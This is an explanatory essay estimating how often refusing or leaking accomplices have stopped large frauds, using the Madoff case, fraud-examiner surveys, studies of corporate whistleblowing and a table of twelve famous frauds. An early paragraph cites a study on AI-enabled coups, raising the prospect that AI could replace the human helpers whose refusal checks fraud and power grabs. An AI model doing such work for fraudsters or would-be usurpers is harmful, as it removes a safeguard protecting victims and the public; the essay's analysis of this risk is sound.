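# How often have refusing or leaking accomplices stopped large frauds?

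## What counts as an accomplice stopping a fraud?

Fraud is deception for gain. In a large fraud, the person who profits most usually needs helpers to keep the false books, sign the false accounts, sell the worthless product and calm the customers who ask questions. Any of these helpers could refuse to continue or tell someone outside the scheme. How often has one of them ended the fraud by doing so?

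Bernard Madoff's fraud illustrates how many people such a scheme can need. Madoff, a New York investment manager, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. It began no later than the early 1970s, according to the Justice Department's *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014), and collapsed in December 2008. Annette Bongiorno and Joann Crupi used old share prices to invent trades that matched the returns Madoff had fixed in advance for clients' accounts. Daniel Bonventre, the director of operations, ordered false ledger entries that hid billions of dollars of liabilities. Two programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, wrote software that produced false trading records for regulators and auditors. A jury convicted all five in March 2014, and the US attorney said that the fraud "could not have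 been the work of one person". Nine other defendants had already pleaded guilty.

The question now also matters in debates about artificial intelligence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups might seize power, observes that even dictators rely on other people and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people. If AI can also do the work of Madoff's bookkeepers and programmers, we may lose whatever protection came from fraudsters needing such people's consent, unless the AI refuses too. The size of that loss depends on how much protection the need for human consent provided.

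### Who can refuse, and who can only tell

In an invented example, a purchasing manager at a building firm approves invoices from a friend's company for gravel that never arrives, and the two split the payments.

| Term | Meaning | In the gravel scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplice | Knowingly does part of the work | The accounts clerk enters the invoices, knowing that no gravel came |
| Unwitting participant | Does work that the scheme uses, without knowing what it serves | The cashier pays every approved invoice and suspects nothing |
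| Bystander | Belongs to the organisation but does none of the scheme's work | The yard foreman notices that no gravel arrives and keeps quiet |
| Refusal | Declining to do one's part, whether or not anyone else hears of it | The clerk stops entering the invoices and tells nobody why |
| Leak | Telling someone outside the scheme, openly or in secret | The foreman posts the delivery log to the firm's auditor |
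| Defection | An accomplice changes sides and gives evidence, often for leniency | The clerk testifies against the manager in return for a lighter sentence |

The clerk, the cashier and the foreman are all insiders, but they have different options. The foreman can leak, but he does no work for the fraud that he could refuse to do. The cashier cannot refuse to take part in a fraud he does not know about, and if he learns of it and keeps making the payments, he becomes an accomplice.

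Real cases are harder to classify because helpers vary in how much they know. *Money Mules*, guidance from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center on people who pass criminals' money through their own bank accounts, divides them into three grades: unwitting, witting and complicit. A typical unwitting mule forwards money for an online sweetheart and keeps a little as a gift. Witting mules are difficult to count, because a helper who deliberately avoided asking questions has every reason to plead ignorance later.

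Much of the evidence about insiders concerns people who were never accomplices. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of these people understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, but only 20–33% were complicit in it. The range reflects cases where the sources left complicity unclear. Fraud made up less than a quarter of the sample. A figure for how often "insiders" or "whistleblowers" bring down a fraud may therefore include more people who knew about the fraud without taking part than accomplices.

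Refusing and leaking also work in different ways. A refusal withholds labour, so its effect depends on replaceability, which is how easily the organisers can find someone or something else to do the refuser's part. A leak works only if the recipient acts on it, so even someone who is easily replaced can leak effectively. The effect of leaking also depends on the leak rate, which is the chance that one informed person leaks in a given year.

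An accomplice who quits before a crime can still be liable for it if their earlier help remains useful to the others. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another; exemption from complicity*, the accomplice escapes liability only by wholly undoing the effect of that help, warning the police in time, or otherwise making a reasonable effort to prevent the crime.

Madoff's programmers stopped work in this way. According to the complaint of the SEC (2009), the US securities regulator, O'Hara and Perez had a crisis of conscience in 2006. They tried to delete about 218 of the 225 special programs but left the monthly backup tapes alone. They each withdrew hundreds of thousands of dollars from their accounts at the firm, then told Madoff they would no longer generate false records. Madoff had his lieutenant, Frank DiPascali, offer them whatever it took to keep them quiet.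 They asked for a raise of nearly 25% and bonuses of more than $60,000 each, saying a larger sum might look suspicious. DiPascali then persuaded them to modify the programs so that he and other employees could produce the reports themselves.

The fraud ran for about two more years. An SEC official said that it "would not have been possible" without the two men. The judge sentenced each of them to two and a half years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Four Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff's Fraudulent Investment Advisory Business Sentenced* (2014), and described their work as the "essential backbone" of the fraud's infrastructure. Both descriptions may be right about the years when the men built and ran the software. But by 2006 the software existed, other people could learn to run it, and the refusal cost Madoff little more than a pay rise.

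### Five outcomes

That refusal left the scheme *unaffected*. When an insider refuses, leaks or defects, four other things can happen:

- The scheme *never starts*, because the people it needs say no or report the approach.
- The organisers *abandon* it after it has begun.
- It is *cut short*: it ends clearly earlier than it otherwise would have.
- It is *exposed late*: someone able to act learns of it, but only after most of the harm is done.

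An insider has stopped a fraud if their refusal or leak kept it from starting, led the organisers to abandon it, or ended it clearly earlier than it would otherwise have ended. Late exposure does not count, though it can still lead to convictions and recover some of the money. Classifying a real case requires judging what would have happened if the insider had gone along, which is seldom easy.

Even apparently simple cases involve some guesswork. In August 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov tried to recruit an employee of an American company to plant malware in its network, so that the conspirators could steal data and threaten to disclose it. This was extortion rather than fraud, but it also required an insider. The employee told the company, which called the FBI, and the Justice Department credits the company and the FBI with stopping the scheme "at its inception". Associated Press' *Russian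 man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) identifies the company as Tesla and puts the offer at $1 million. One person's decision seems to have stopped the scheme, but the employee both refused and reported. If the employee had only refused, Kriuchkov could have tried a colleague, and we can't know whether the colleague would have refused too.

When a fraud is abandoned, it is harder to tell whether an accomplice stopped it. Suppose the clerk in the gravel scheme stops entering invoices and the manager abandons the fraud. The clerk's refusal may have been decisive, or the manager may have heard that an audit was coming and already wanted an excuse to stop.

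Whether a leak cuts a fraud short or only exposes it late depends on how long the fraud would otherwise have lasted. If O'Hara and Perez had gone to the SEC in 2006 and the SEC had acted, Madoff's fraud would have ended about two years sooner. That is a small part of a scheme more than three decades old, but it would have spared everyone who invested in those two years, so it seems right to call it cutting the fraud short. The same report in November 2008 would have achieved almost nothing, because the scheme was about to fail anyway. A Ponzi scheme owes more than it has and must eventually collapse, whereas the gravel scheme could go on until the manager retires, so an equally prompt leak may save far more in one than in the other.

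Refusals that changed nothing rarely end up in a court file, as the programmers' did, so finding them takes a different kind of evidence. *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2010) compared American companies whose material accounting manipulations were disclosed between 1982 and 2005 with similar companies that had not manipulated their accounts. In the three years before the manipulation, the manipulating companies lost their chief financial officers (CFOs) significantly more often. The researchers read this as consistent with CFOs losing their jobs for saying no to the chief executive. If that reading is right, some refusals delayed the manipulation only until the company hired a successor. Turnover is indirect evidence, though, because a CFO may also leave because the business is doing badly, which is when the temptation to manipulate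 is likely to be strongest.

### What the record leaves out

Case histories cover only the frauds that somebody found, and most frauds probably go undetected. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate that at most about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. Because insider tips are one way frauds come to light, a fraud whose accomplices all kept quiet is more likely to stay hidden, along with those accomplices. The share of known frauds that insiders exposed therefore overstates how effective insiders are. The problem is worse in samples of whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that theirs contains only people whose tips succeeded, and leaves out failed tips and wrongdoing that no one reported.

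The other gap makes insiders look less effective than they are, because some refusals leave little trace. If a manager sounds out a bookkeeper and drops the idea when the bookkeeper says no, no money moves, and the bookkeeper may have nothing to report beyond an odd conversation. The need for accomplices does the most good in such cases, but studies of offenders can't find them. For *The Ties that Bind*, Free and Murphy (2015) interviewed 37 people convicted of fraud to learn why people join others in committing it. Someone who declined to join would not have been convicted, and so would not be in such a sample.

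Some schemes also end inside the company, out of public view. Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, examined the internal records of several large multinationals and found an average of more than two substantiated instances of misconduct per firm per week. Misconduct is a much wider category than fraud, but those records presumably include some schemes that ended early because a colleague complained and that never reached the courts or the press.

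Surveys of accountants give some idea of how common quiet refusals are. In 2017 IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, published a summary of an online survey with 662 responses from 23 countries, most heavily from Spain, Germany and Poland. It found that 64% had at some point been pressured to act against their professional ethics or against tax or accounting law. Among 304 respondents, 68% did not do as asked, either refusing on ethical grounds or talking the other person out of it. CBS News' *CFOs Feel Pressure To Lie* reported an older American survey of 141 finance chiefs that suggests something similar. Chief executives had pressed 17% of them to misrepresent results, while 5% admitted to having broken accounting rules in the previous five years. ACCA's *The new era of ethical challenges for professional accountants* (2024) shows that the pressure continues. It draws on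 more than 1,100 responses to a survey by an international accountancy body, in which 24% had felt such pressure within three years.

These figures need some discounting, because people admit to refusing more readily than to complying, and because the most common requests in the European survey were modest, such as delaying the recognition of a cost or adjusting inventory values. More important, a count of refusals leaves out what the manager did next. The European respondents who were pressured more than once eventually left their jobs, and may have been replaced by someone more willing to comply.

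A rough calculation shows that refusals are much more likely to stop a fraud that needs several helpers than one that needs a single helper. Suppose each accountant refuses with a probability of 68%, independently of the others. If a manager needs one helper and can ask three people, all three will refuse only 31% of the time (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68). If the manager needs all three to agree, at least one will refuse about 97% of the time (1 − 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32). Independence is a strong assumption, though, because people with the same training, or the same fear of the same boss, may all refuse or all comply. This correlation removes much of the manager's advantage in being able to ask several people, and also much of the protection when a fraud needs many helpers.

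The answer can change a lot once undetected frauds and schemes that never found a helper are included. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators know of 100 frauds and that insiders stopped 30 of them. If only a third of frauds are detected, another 200 went undetected, and the insiders' share falls from 30% to 10% unless they quietly ended some of those too. If organisers also gave up 10 schemes because nobody would join, insiders stopped 40 schemes out of 310, or 13%. If organisers gave up 100, the figure is 130 out of 400, or about a third. Economists have ways of estimating the detection rate. Surveys of accountants come closest to counting the schemes that never found a helper, but they count people who came under pressure rather than schemes.

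## What share of frauds do insiders expose?

Employees expose between an eighth and a quarter of the frauds that come to light, depending on the kind of fraud and how researchers count. Most frauds probably never come to light, so employees' share of all frauds is much smaller, perhaps 6%. Accomplices are a minority of the employees who speak up, and may expose only 1% or 2% of all frauds. The estimates for all frauds are much less certain than the range for known frauds, because they combine figures from poorly matched samples.

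### Tips to fraud examiners

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The cases involve occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves by misusing the resources of the organisation they work for. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on an online survey in which examiners described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who the perpetrator was. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses, and these came from 143 countries and territories.

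Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common route. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Multiplying 43% by 55% suggests that employees' tips uncovered about 24% of the frauds. The true figure may be a little higher, because 14% of tips were anonymous and some of those probably came from employees.

Confessions account for only 1% to 2% of discoveries, and for 16 of the 1,044 cases in ACFE's breakdown of losses by method of detection. Confession is the only category that must involve someone who took part in the fraud, but it is a poor measure of how many accomplices exposed one. Some of those who confessed had presumably acted alone, and an accomplice who reported the others could appear in the survey as an employee with a tip. The accomplices' share of discoveries could therefore be anywhere from about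 1% to nearly a quarter, and narrowing that range requires evidence about who the tipsters were.

Tips do not arrive especially early either. Frauds exposed by a tip had run for a median of 12 months, the same as the whole sample, while those caught by automated transaction monitoring had run for 7 months. Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel found their frauds after a median of 11 months, against 17 months for those without one. This is some evidence that making it easier to leak shortens frauds, but organisations with hotlines probably also have better accountants and stricter managers, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

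Like any record of known frauds, a sample supplied by investigators cannot show how often insiders keep quiet or managers ignore their tips. The entry rules may also favour tips, since a perpetrator is easier to identify when an informant gives a name than when an audit finds stock missing. About 59% of the respondents were in-house examiners, who may get many of their cases from company hotlines. Asking for each examiner's largest case skews the sample towards bigger losses, although the median loss was only $104,000.

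A bigger limitation is that ACFE's cases are frauds against an employer, whereas in Madoff's fraud the employer was the fraudster and the clients were the victims. Financial statement fraud, the category closest to the big corporate scandals, made up only 6% of ACFE's cases. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor. That makes sense when a colleague is stealing from the firm, but if the supervisor is running the fraud, telling them only warns the organiser.

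### Who revealed frauds at large American companies

The best evidence on frauds in which the company itself deceives people comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales, the economists who estimated that at most a third of corporate frauds are detected. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and tried to identify who had exposed each one.

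Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started from securities class actions, which are lawsuits that shareholders bring together after losing money. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so few large frauds could become public without one. Because many of the suits have little merit, they cut 2,171 suits down to 216 cases, according to the final manuscript. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million, and cases where management had not started the fraud or could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements. The remaining 216 are still alleged frauds. All of them settled before a verdict, partly because executives' insurance does not pay out if a court finds fraud.

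The economists and a research assistant then read about 800 news articles per case to find who had first started the exposure. The assistant and at least one of the economists coded each case independently, and the economists recoded all of them a year later. They also checked share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the moment they had chosen as the start of the exposure. Because they credited whoever came first, their choice sometimes differed from a case's public reputation. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the economists credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had raised the alarm about the energy company earlier.

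| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 "external" cases | Share of all 216 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 12.0% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 9.7% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% | 7.9% |
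| The company's management or board | 64 | – | 29.6% |

Dyck and colleagues count a discovery as external if anyone other than management or the board made it, including employees. Employees made more of these discoveries than any other group, but no group dominated. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements barely changes the employees' share but raises the media's to almost a quarter. Journalists seem to concentrate on the biggest scandals because those make the best stories.

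An earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), put the employee share at 19%, and that figure still circulates. Much of the difference probably comes from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. Because short sellers have good reasons to hide their part in exposing a fraud, the economists credited them in the later version whenever the number of shares sold short had risen unusually far in the three months before the fraud came out. This moved ten cases from those credited to the company itself into the external group, which grew from 142 to 152. The number of employee cases stayed at 26, so their share fell from 18.3% to 17.1%. The rest of the gap may reflect other changes in coding.

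The choice of denominator matters more than this revision. Employees revealed 12% of all 216 frauds. If "insiders" also includes managers and directors, insiders revealed 90 of the 216, or 42%. But most of the 64 cases that the company itself revealed came with a change of management or a financial crisis that forced a restructuring. New managers who find their predecessors' false accounts were never accomplices, and managers who admit to a fraud because the money has run out may have been accomplices but have hardly stopped it.

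The figure for employees may also be too low, because some of them talk to journalists or investors in secret. The economists credited the media only when a story cited no source, not even an anonymous one, and they concede that an employee could still have tipped off the reporter. In the 112 cases they were most confident about, employees' share was only slightly higher, at 18.8%. This result supports their coding, but they would have missed a well-hidden source in those cases too.

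Dyck and colleagues say that few frauds can happen without the knowledge, and often the support, of several employees, but that most of those employees are not accomplices. They also looked at the whistleblowers' possible motives and found that avoiding legal liability seemed relevant in 35% of the cases where the whistleblower's name was known. Weston Smith, a vice president at the healthcare company HealthSouth, was plainly an accomplice and received a 27-month prison sentence. Others with the same motive may have taken no part in the fraud and merely feared the consequences of staying silent. The 35% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on accomplices' share of whistleblowers than to a direct measure of it.

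The employees' share also depends on the rewards for speaking up. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample, against 14% in other industries. Only 17 of the cases were in healthcare, but the difference is statistically significant and remained when the economists allowed for the industry's heavier regulation and flatter hierarchies. Three of the whistleblowers' suits had already paid out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Without such a reward, speaking up seemed likely to do an employee more harm than good, since 82% of the named whistleblowers lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

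Legal protection seems to have had less effect. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, strengthened protections for employees who report fraud. Their share of external discoveries then fell from 18% to 13%, while the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. The later period had only 38 cases, and the employees' share could have fallen because auditors were finding frauds before employees reported them. Still, the contrast with healthcare suggests that the average share of frauds employees expose depends partly on their incentives, and that better incentives could raise it substantially.

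### What whistleblowers add to enforcement

Employees who do not expose a fraud can still help regulators prove it. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared American enforcement cases with and without an employee whistleblower. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and employees paid larger penalties, guilty executives spent longer in prison, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

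In a summary of an earlier draft, Call, Martin and colleagues reported that 145 of the 1,133 enforcement actions in their data from 1978 to 2012, or 13%, involved at least one whistleblower. In those cases, the company paid about $77 million more on average than in cases without a whistleblower, the employees at fault paid $39 million more, and prison sentences were about 22 months longer.

The 13% is close to the 12% of cases that employees revealed in the class-action sample, but Call and colleagues counted any complaint made between the start of the violation and the end of the regulators' proceedings. Some of these whistleblowers may therefore have come forward when the investigation was already well under way.

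It is also hard to know how much of the extra punishment the whistleblowers caused, because the worst frauds may be more likely to prompt someone to complain and would have drawn heavy penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for the length of the violation, the fall in the share price when it became public, the number of senior executives involved and other signs of seriousness. They then attributed 21% of all the penalties in their data to whistleblowers' help. A second method, which reweights the cases to make those with and without whistleblowers more alike, gave 27.5%. Neither method can correct for differences the researchers could not observe, such as how much incriminating paperwork the company kept.

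The draft found that enforcement took about ten months longer overall when a whistleblower was involved, while the published finding was that regulators began proceedings sooner. These can both be true, because an informant may give regulators a reason to start early and then a lot to investigate. But these results don't directly show whether whistleblowers stopped frauds. Even prompt proceedings may begin after a fraud has ended, and a longer prison sentence doesn't undo the years it ran. The data also leave out complaints that led to no enforcement action, so they don't show how often a leak to the authorities achieves nothing.

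### Estimating how many frauds stay hidden

The shares so far cover only known frauds. Converting them into shares of all frauds requires the detection rate, which is hard to determine because nobody can directly count the frauds that stayed hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues estimated it using a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny.

Those companies were the clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke late that year, Andersen collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons not to miss any fraud they inherited. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for the next big scandal. Since nobody had foreseen the collapse,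 companies could not have improved their behavior in anticipation of it.

The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had used other auditors, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Suppose that a share *f* of companies in both groups was committing fraud, and that ordinary scrutiny exposes a share *d* of those frauds. Among companies with other auditors, the share caught is then *f* × *d*. If the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud, the share caught among them is simply *f*. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown *f* and leaves the detection rate:

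*d* = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients

In a hypothetical example, if investigators caught 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies committing fraud, the detection rate at the other companies would be one third, leaving two thirds of their frauds hidden.

The actual result depends on what counts as fraud, and Dyck and colleagues used four measures:

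| Measure | Number of cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to reveal | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases in which the SEC took action | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate, 33%, combines the securities frauds that auditors helped to reveal with the corrected accounts, and has a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%. They preferred these two measures because a new auditor is much more likely to find false accounts than, for example, a secret price-fixing deal. Pooling all four measures gives 38%. They estimate that about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

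The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse, which may seem doubtful given Andersen's reputation. If its clients had committed 20% more fraud than the others, the true detection rate would be 40% rather than 33%. The economists checked eight indicators for 1998–2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. Four of the indicators counted frauds or errors that had already come to light. These are weak evidence, because a lenient auditor would have left more of them undiscovered. The other four were more useful because they came from scores that predict manipulation from patterns in a company's published accounts.

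The economists also compared the two groups in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference in how often frauds came to light. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, they should have kept getting caught more often. The later comparison also helps check whether some of the frauds that seemed hidden had just come out later, since the main comparison covers only about two years. In that case, more frauds should have come to light at companies with other auditors than at Andersen's former clients in 2004–2006, and that did not happen.

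The calculation also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, which is almost certainly false. About a quarter of these clients, for instance, kept the same audit partner, who moved to another firm and took the account along. Any frauds the scrutiny missed would make the 33% estimate too high. If it exposed only 80% of them, the true detection rate would be 26% (0.33 × 0.8). Greater vigilance towards all companies after Enron would also inflate the estimate, by raising the detection rate at other companies above normal. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their 33% as an upper bound.

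That description is a little too strong, because the estimate is an upper bound only if Andersen's clients were like other auditors' clients. Some of the results also depend heavily on which companies are included. Andersen had an unusually large number of clients in communications and transport. When the economists left that sector out, the detection rate for frauds that auditors helped to reveal doubled from 29% to 59%, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The whole comparison included only 21 such frauds, so a handful of cases can change the rate that much. The rate for corrected accounts changed little, from 34% to 36%, so the best estimate rests mainly on them. But a company can correct its accounts after an honest mistake, and the economists acknowledge that they use the word "fraud" loosely and cannot establish intent.

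Other methods suggest the detection rate could be far lower. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anastasia Zakolyukina, which implies that only 6% of accounting manipulation is detected. But that model covers a much broader range of behaviour, since it also implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts. For serious misreporting at large companies, a detection rate of one third seems a reasonable working figure, though it could be far too high.

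### From known frauds to all frauds

If a third of corporate frauds are detected and employees reveal 19% of those, employees reveal about 6% of all corporate frauds (0.33 × 0.19). Using the later figure of 17% makes almost no difference. But both percentages exclude frauds that companies revealed themselves. The calculation should include these, which lowers employees' share of known frauds to 12% and their share of all frauds to 4%. Counting managers and directors as insiders too raises the insiders' share of all frauds to about 14%.

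Accomplices account for only part of the 6%. In the sample of 30 notable whistleblowers, 20–33% had been complicit in the wrongdoing. Applying that range to the 6% suggests that accomplices expose 1–2% of corporate frauds, and applying it to 4% gives roughly 1%.

The detection rate and the employees' share can be combined fairly well because both come from large American companies around the turn of the century, but the detection rate is based mainly on corrected accounts, while the employees' share covers all kinds of securities fraud. If the 47% detection rate for securities fraud is the right one to use, employees reveal about 8% of frauds rather than 6%.

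The complicity figure fits much less well, because most of those 30 whistleblowers did not report fraud. The range of 20–33% represents only six to ten people, so another random sample of 30 could easily have included half as many or nearly twice as many. People who took part in a fraud may also be less willing to speak than uninvolved colleagues, or more willing if they expect to be caught and want leniency. Still, 35% of named corporate whistleblowers may have wanted to avoid liability, which suggests that the range is at least plausible for fraud.

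Because of these mismatches, the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Multiplying the lowest figures (a 24% detection rate, 12% of known frauds revealed by employees and 20% of those employees complicit) gives 0.6%. The highest (52%, 19% and 33%) give 3.3%. Neither is a formal limit, and a detection rate near Zakolyukina's would put the share well below 0.6%. But the share could reach 10% only if accomplices were behind many of the discoveries that the economists credited to journalists, analysts and short sellers.

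All of these percentages count late exposures along with early ones, and they leave out accomplices whose refusal made the organisers give up.

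## What ended the largest known frauds?

Of twelve famous frauds exposed between 1973 and 2020, one ended because an accomplice confessed and six because another insider leaked. Outsiders exposed two, and three lasted until the money ran out. Insiders ended seven of the twelve, whereas employees revealed only 12% of the cases in the class-action sample. But famous frauds are not a representative sample, and several of the seven were close to collapse when the insider spoke. Individual cases are most useful for judging who refused or leaked and when, who listened, and how much longer the fraud might have lasted.

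### Twelve frauds and one allegation

The table below lists a fraud as ended by an insider if an insider's leak set off the events that ended it, even if a journalist, auditor or regulator did the rest. It lists a fraud as ended by lack of cash if, before anyone's disclosure took effect, the organisers could no longer pay what they owed. The number of people who knew is the least reliable column because it mostly counts people who were charged or convicted, and so misses those who knew but were not charged.

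| Fraud | Years running | Roughly how many knew | Known refusal | Leak, and whether anyone heeded it | What finally ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Funding (US insurance) | About 9, to 1973 | 22 convicted; about two dozen more suspected | Several executives quit | Tip in 1971 led nowhere; leak in 1973 worked, slowly | Another insider: a dismissed employee's leak |
| Madoff (US investments) | 35 or more, to 2008 | At least 14 convicted | Two programmers, 2006 | No accomplice leaked; the SEC mishandled outsiders' warnings | Lack of cash |
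| Enron (US energy) | About 4, to 2001 | More than 30 charged | Head of research objected to deals | Vice president's memo to the chairman, 2001; little effect | Outsiders: press and short sellers, then a loss of credit |
| WorldCom (US telecoms) | About 3, to 2002 | 6 convicted; dozens knew or suspected | Accountants objected, then complied | Internal auditors told the board's audit committee; heeded | Another insider: the internal auditors |
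| HealthSouth (US healthcare) | 7 or more, to 2003 | At least 15 pleaded guilty | A finance vice president, 1999; a treasurer quit | Internal complaint in 1999 ignored; confession in 2003 heeded | An accomplice: a former finance chief |
| Parmalat (Italian dairy) | 13 or more, to 2003 | More than a dozen convicted | None known | None known to have mattered | Lack of cash: a missed bond payment |
| Satyam (Indian IT) | 5 or more, to 2009 | 10 convicted | None known | Anonymous email to a director weeks before the end; no clear effect | Lack of cash: the chairman confessed when he could not fill the gap |
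| Olympus (Japanese cameras and medical devices) | About 20, to 2011 | A small circle of executives and outside bankers | None known before 2011 | Documents to a magazine, then a dismissed chief executive's disclosures; heeded | Another insider |
| Volkswagen (German cars) | About 9, to 2015 | Probably dozens | Engineers objected in 2006; managers overruled them | An employee admitted the cheating in 2015, when regulators were already close | Outsiders: researchers' road tests |
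| 1MDB (Malaysian state fund) | About 6, to 2015 | Unknown; people in several countries | Chairman resigned, 2009 | Documents to journalists, 2015; heeded abroad, suppressed at home until 2018 | Another insider: a partner firm's former employee |
| Theranos (US blood tests) | About 6, to 2016 | 2 convicted; many laboratory staff saw problems | Laboratory staff quit, 2014 | Managers dismissed complaints; a reporter and regulators acted in 2015 | Another insider: former employees |
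| Wirecard (German payments) | 5 or more, to 2020 | Unknown; 3 went on trial | Finance staff in Singapore complained | Documents to the press, 2018; German regulators sided with the company | Another insider's documents, followed by two audits |
| Tricolor (US car loans), partly alleged | About 7, to 2025 | 4 charged, of whom 2 pleaded guilty | None known | None known | Lenders' questions, then bankruptcy |

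Tricolor, which sold used cars on credit, collapsed in September 2025. That December, prosecutors charged its founder and chief operating officer, alleging that the company had pledged the same loans to more than one lender. Two finance executives pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate. Their pleas are good evidence of fraud but do not prove the charges against the founder, so Tricolor appears in the table but is not included in the count.

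Someone refused to go along or resigned in at least five of the twelve frauds: Equity Funding, Madoff, HealthSouth, 1MDB and Theranos. At Enron, WorldCom and Volkswagen, staff objected but then gave way or lost the argument. None of these refusals ended a fraud by itself, though people who left Theranos helped end the fraud there by later talking to a reporter and to regulators.

### Equity Funding

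Equity Funding, a Los Angeles company, sold packages in which customers bought mutual-fund shares and borrowed against them to pay for life insurance. According to *United States of America v. Julian S. H. Weiner* (1978), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling on three of its auditors, the company traded honestly and at a profit until 1964. After that it published false accounts, at first by recording customer loans that did not exist.

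Around 1970, Equity Funding's managers also began inventing insurance policies and selling them to other insurers. Robertson (1973), in *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, explained why this could not last. On a fake policy with an annual premium of $100, the insurer that bought it paid Equity Funding a net $80 in the first year. From the second year, Equity Funding owed that insurer $90 a year in renewal premiums that no customer was paying. To raise the $90, it had to sell new fake policies with annual premiums of about $112. A year later it owed about $191 on both batches and had to sell more fake policies, with premiums of about $239. At those rates, with no other source of cash, the total premiums on the fake policies had to more than double every year.

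The fraud also needed a lot of people. A grand jury indicted 22 people, including many officers and directors, and all were found guilty, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). Robertson estimated that at least two dozen junior record-keepers came to suspect something. Some data-processing staff knew that the company never sent bills for one fast-growing block of policies. A few young women in a small office nearby invented application forms and health records for the fake policies, apparently without understanding why.

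Some executives refused. In January 1972 the vice president for investment at Bankers National, an insurer that Equity Funding had bought, resigned after three months of pressure to shift assets to the parent company. Fred Levin, Equity Funding's second-in-command, offered him a big raise to stay. When he declined and explained why, Levin said he admired his integrity and told him, "But now we're trapped." They parted on fairly good terms, and the fraud went on for another 14 months.

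By then the SEC had missed one chance to uncover the fraud. In late 1971 a local lawyer told its Los Angeles office that Equity Funding might be misstating its assets, and staff questioned present and former finance officers about the accounts. In *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*, Garrett (1973) gave the Senate the SEC's internal records of what followed. The witnesses reported nothing improper, and the fraud continued. The SEC later learned that at least one of them had withheld what he knew and had apparently tried to extort money from Equity Funding's managers in return for his silence. A lawyer at the U.S. Supreme Court hearing described the SEC's response as a quick investigation that amounted to essentially no action.

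The leak that worked came from Ronald Secrist, whom the company fired in February 1973. In early March he told his story to New York's insurance department and to Raymond Dirks, a stock analyst who specialised in insurers. *In the Matter of The Boston Company Institutional Investors, Inc* (Markun, 1978), an SEC judge's decision, records what Dirks passed on to an investor. Secrist claimed that six people, including him, had left within a month because they were pressed to sign false statements and do improper accounting, and that others had refused to sign Bankers National's accounts. He also feared for his life. His central claim was right, but some of his other allegations later proved false, so his count of refusals may be unreliable.

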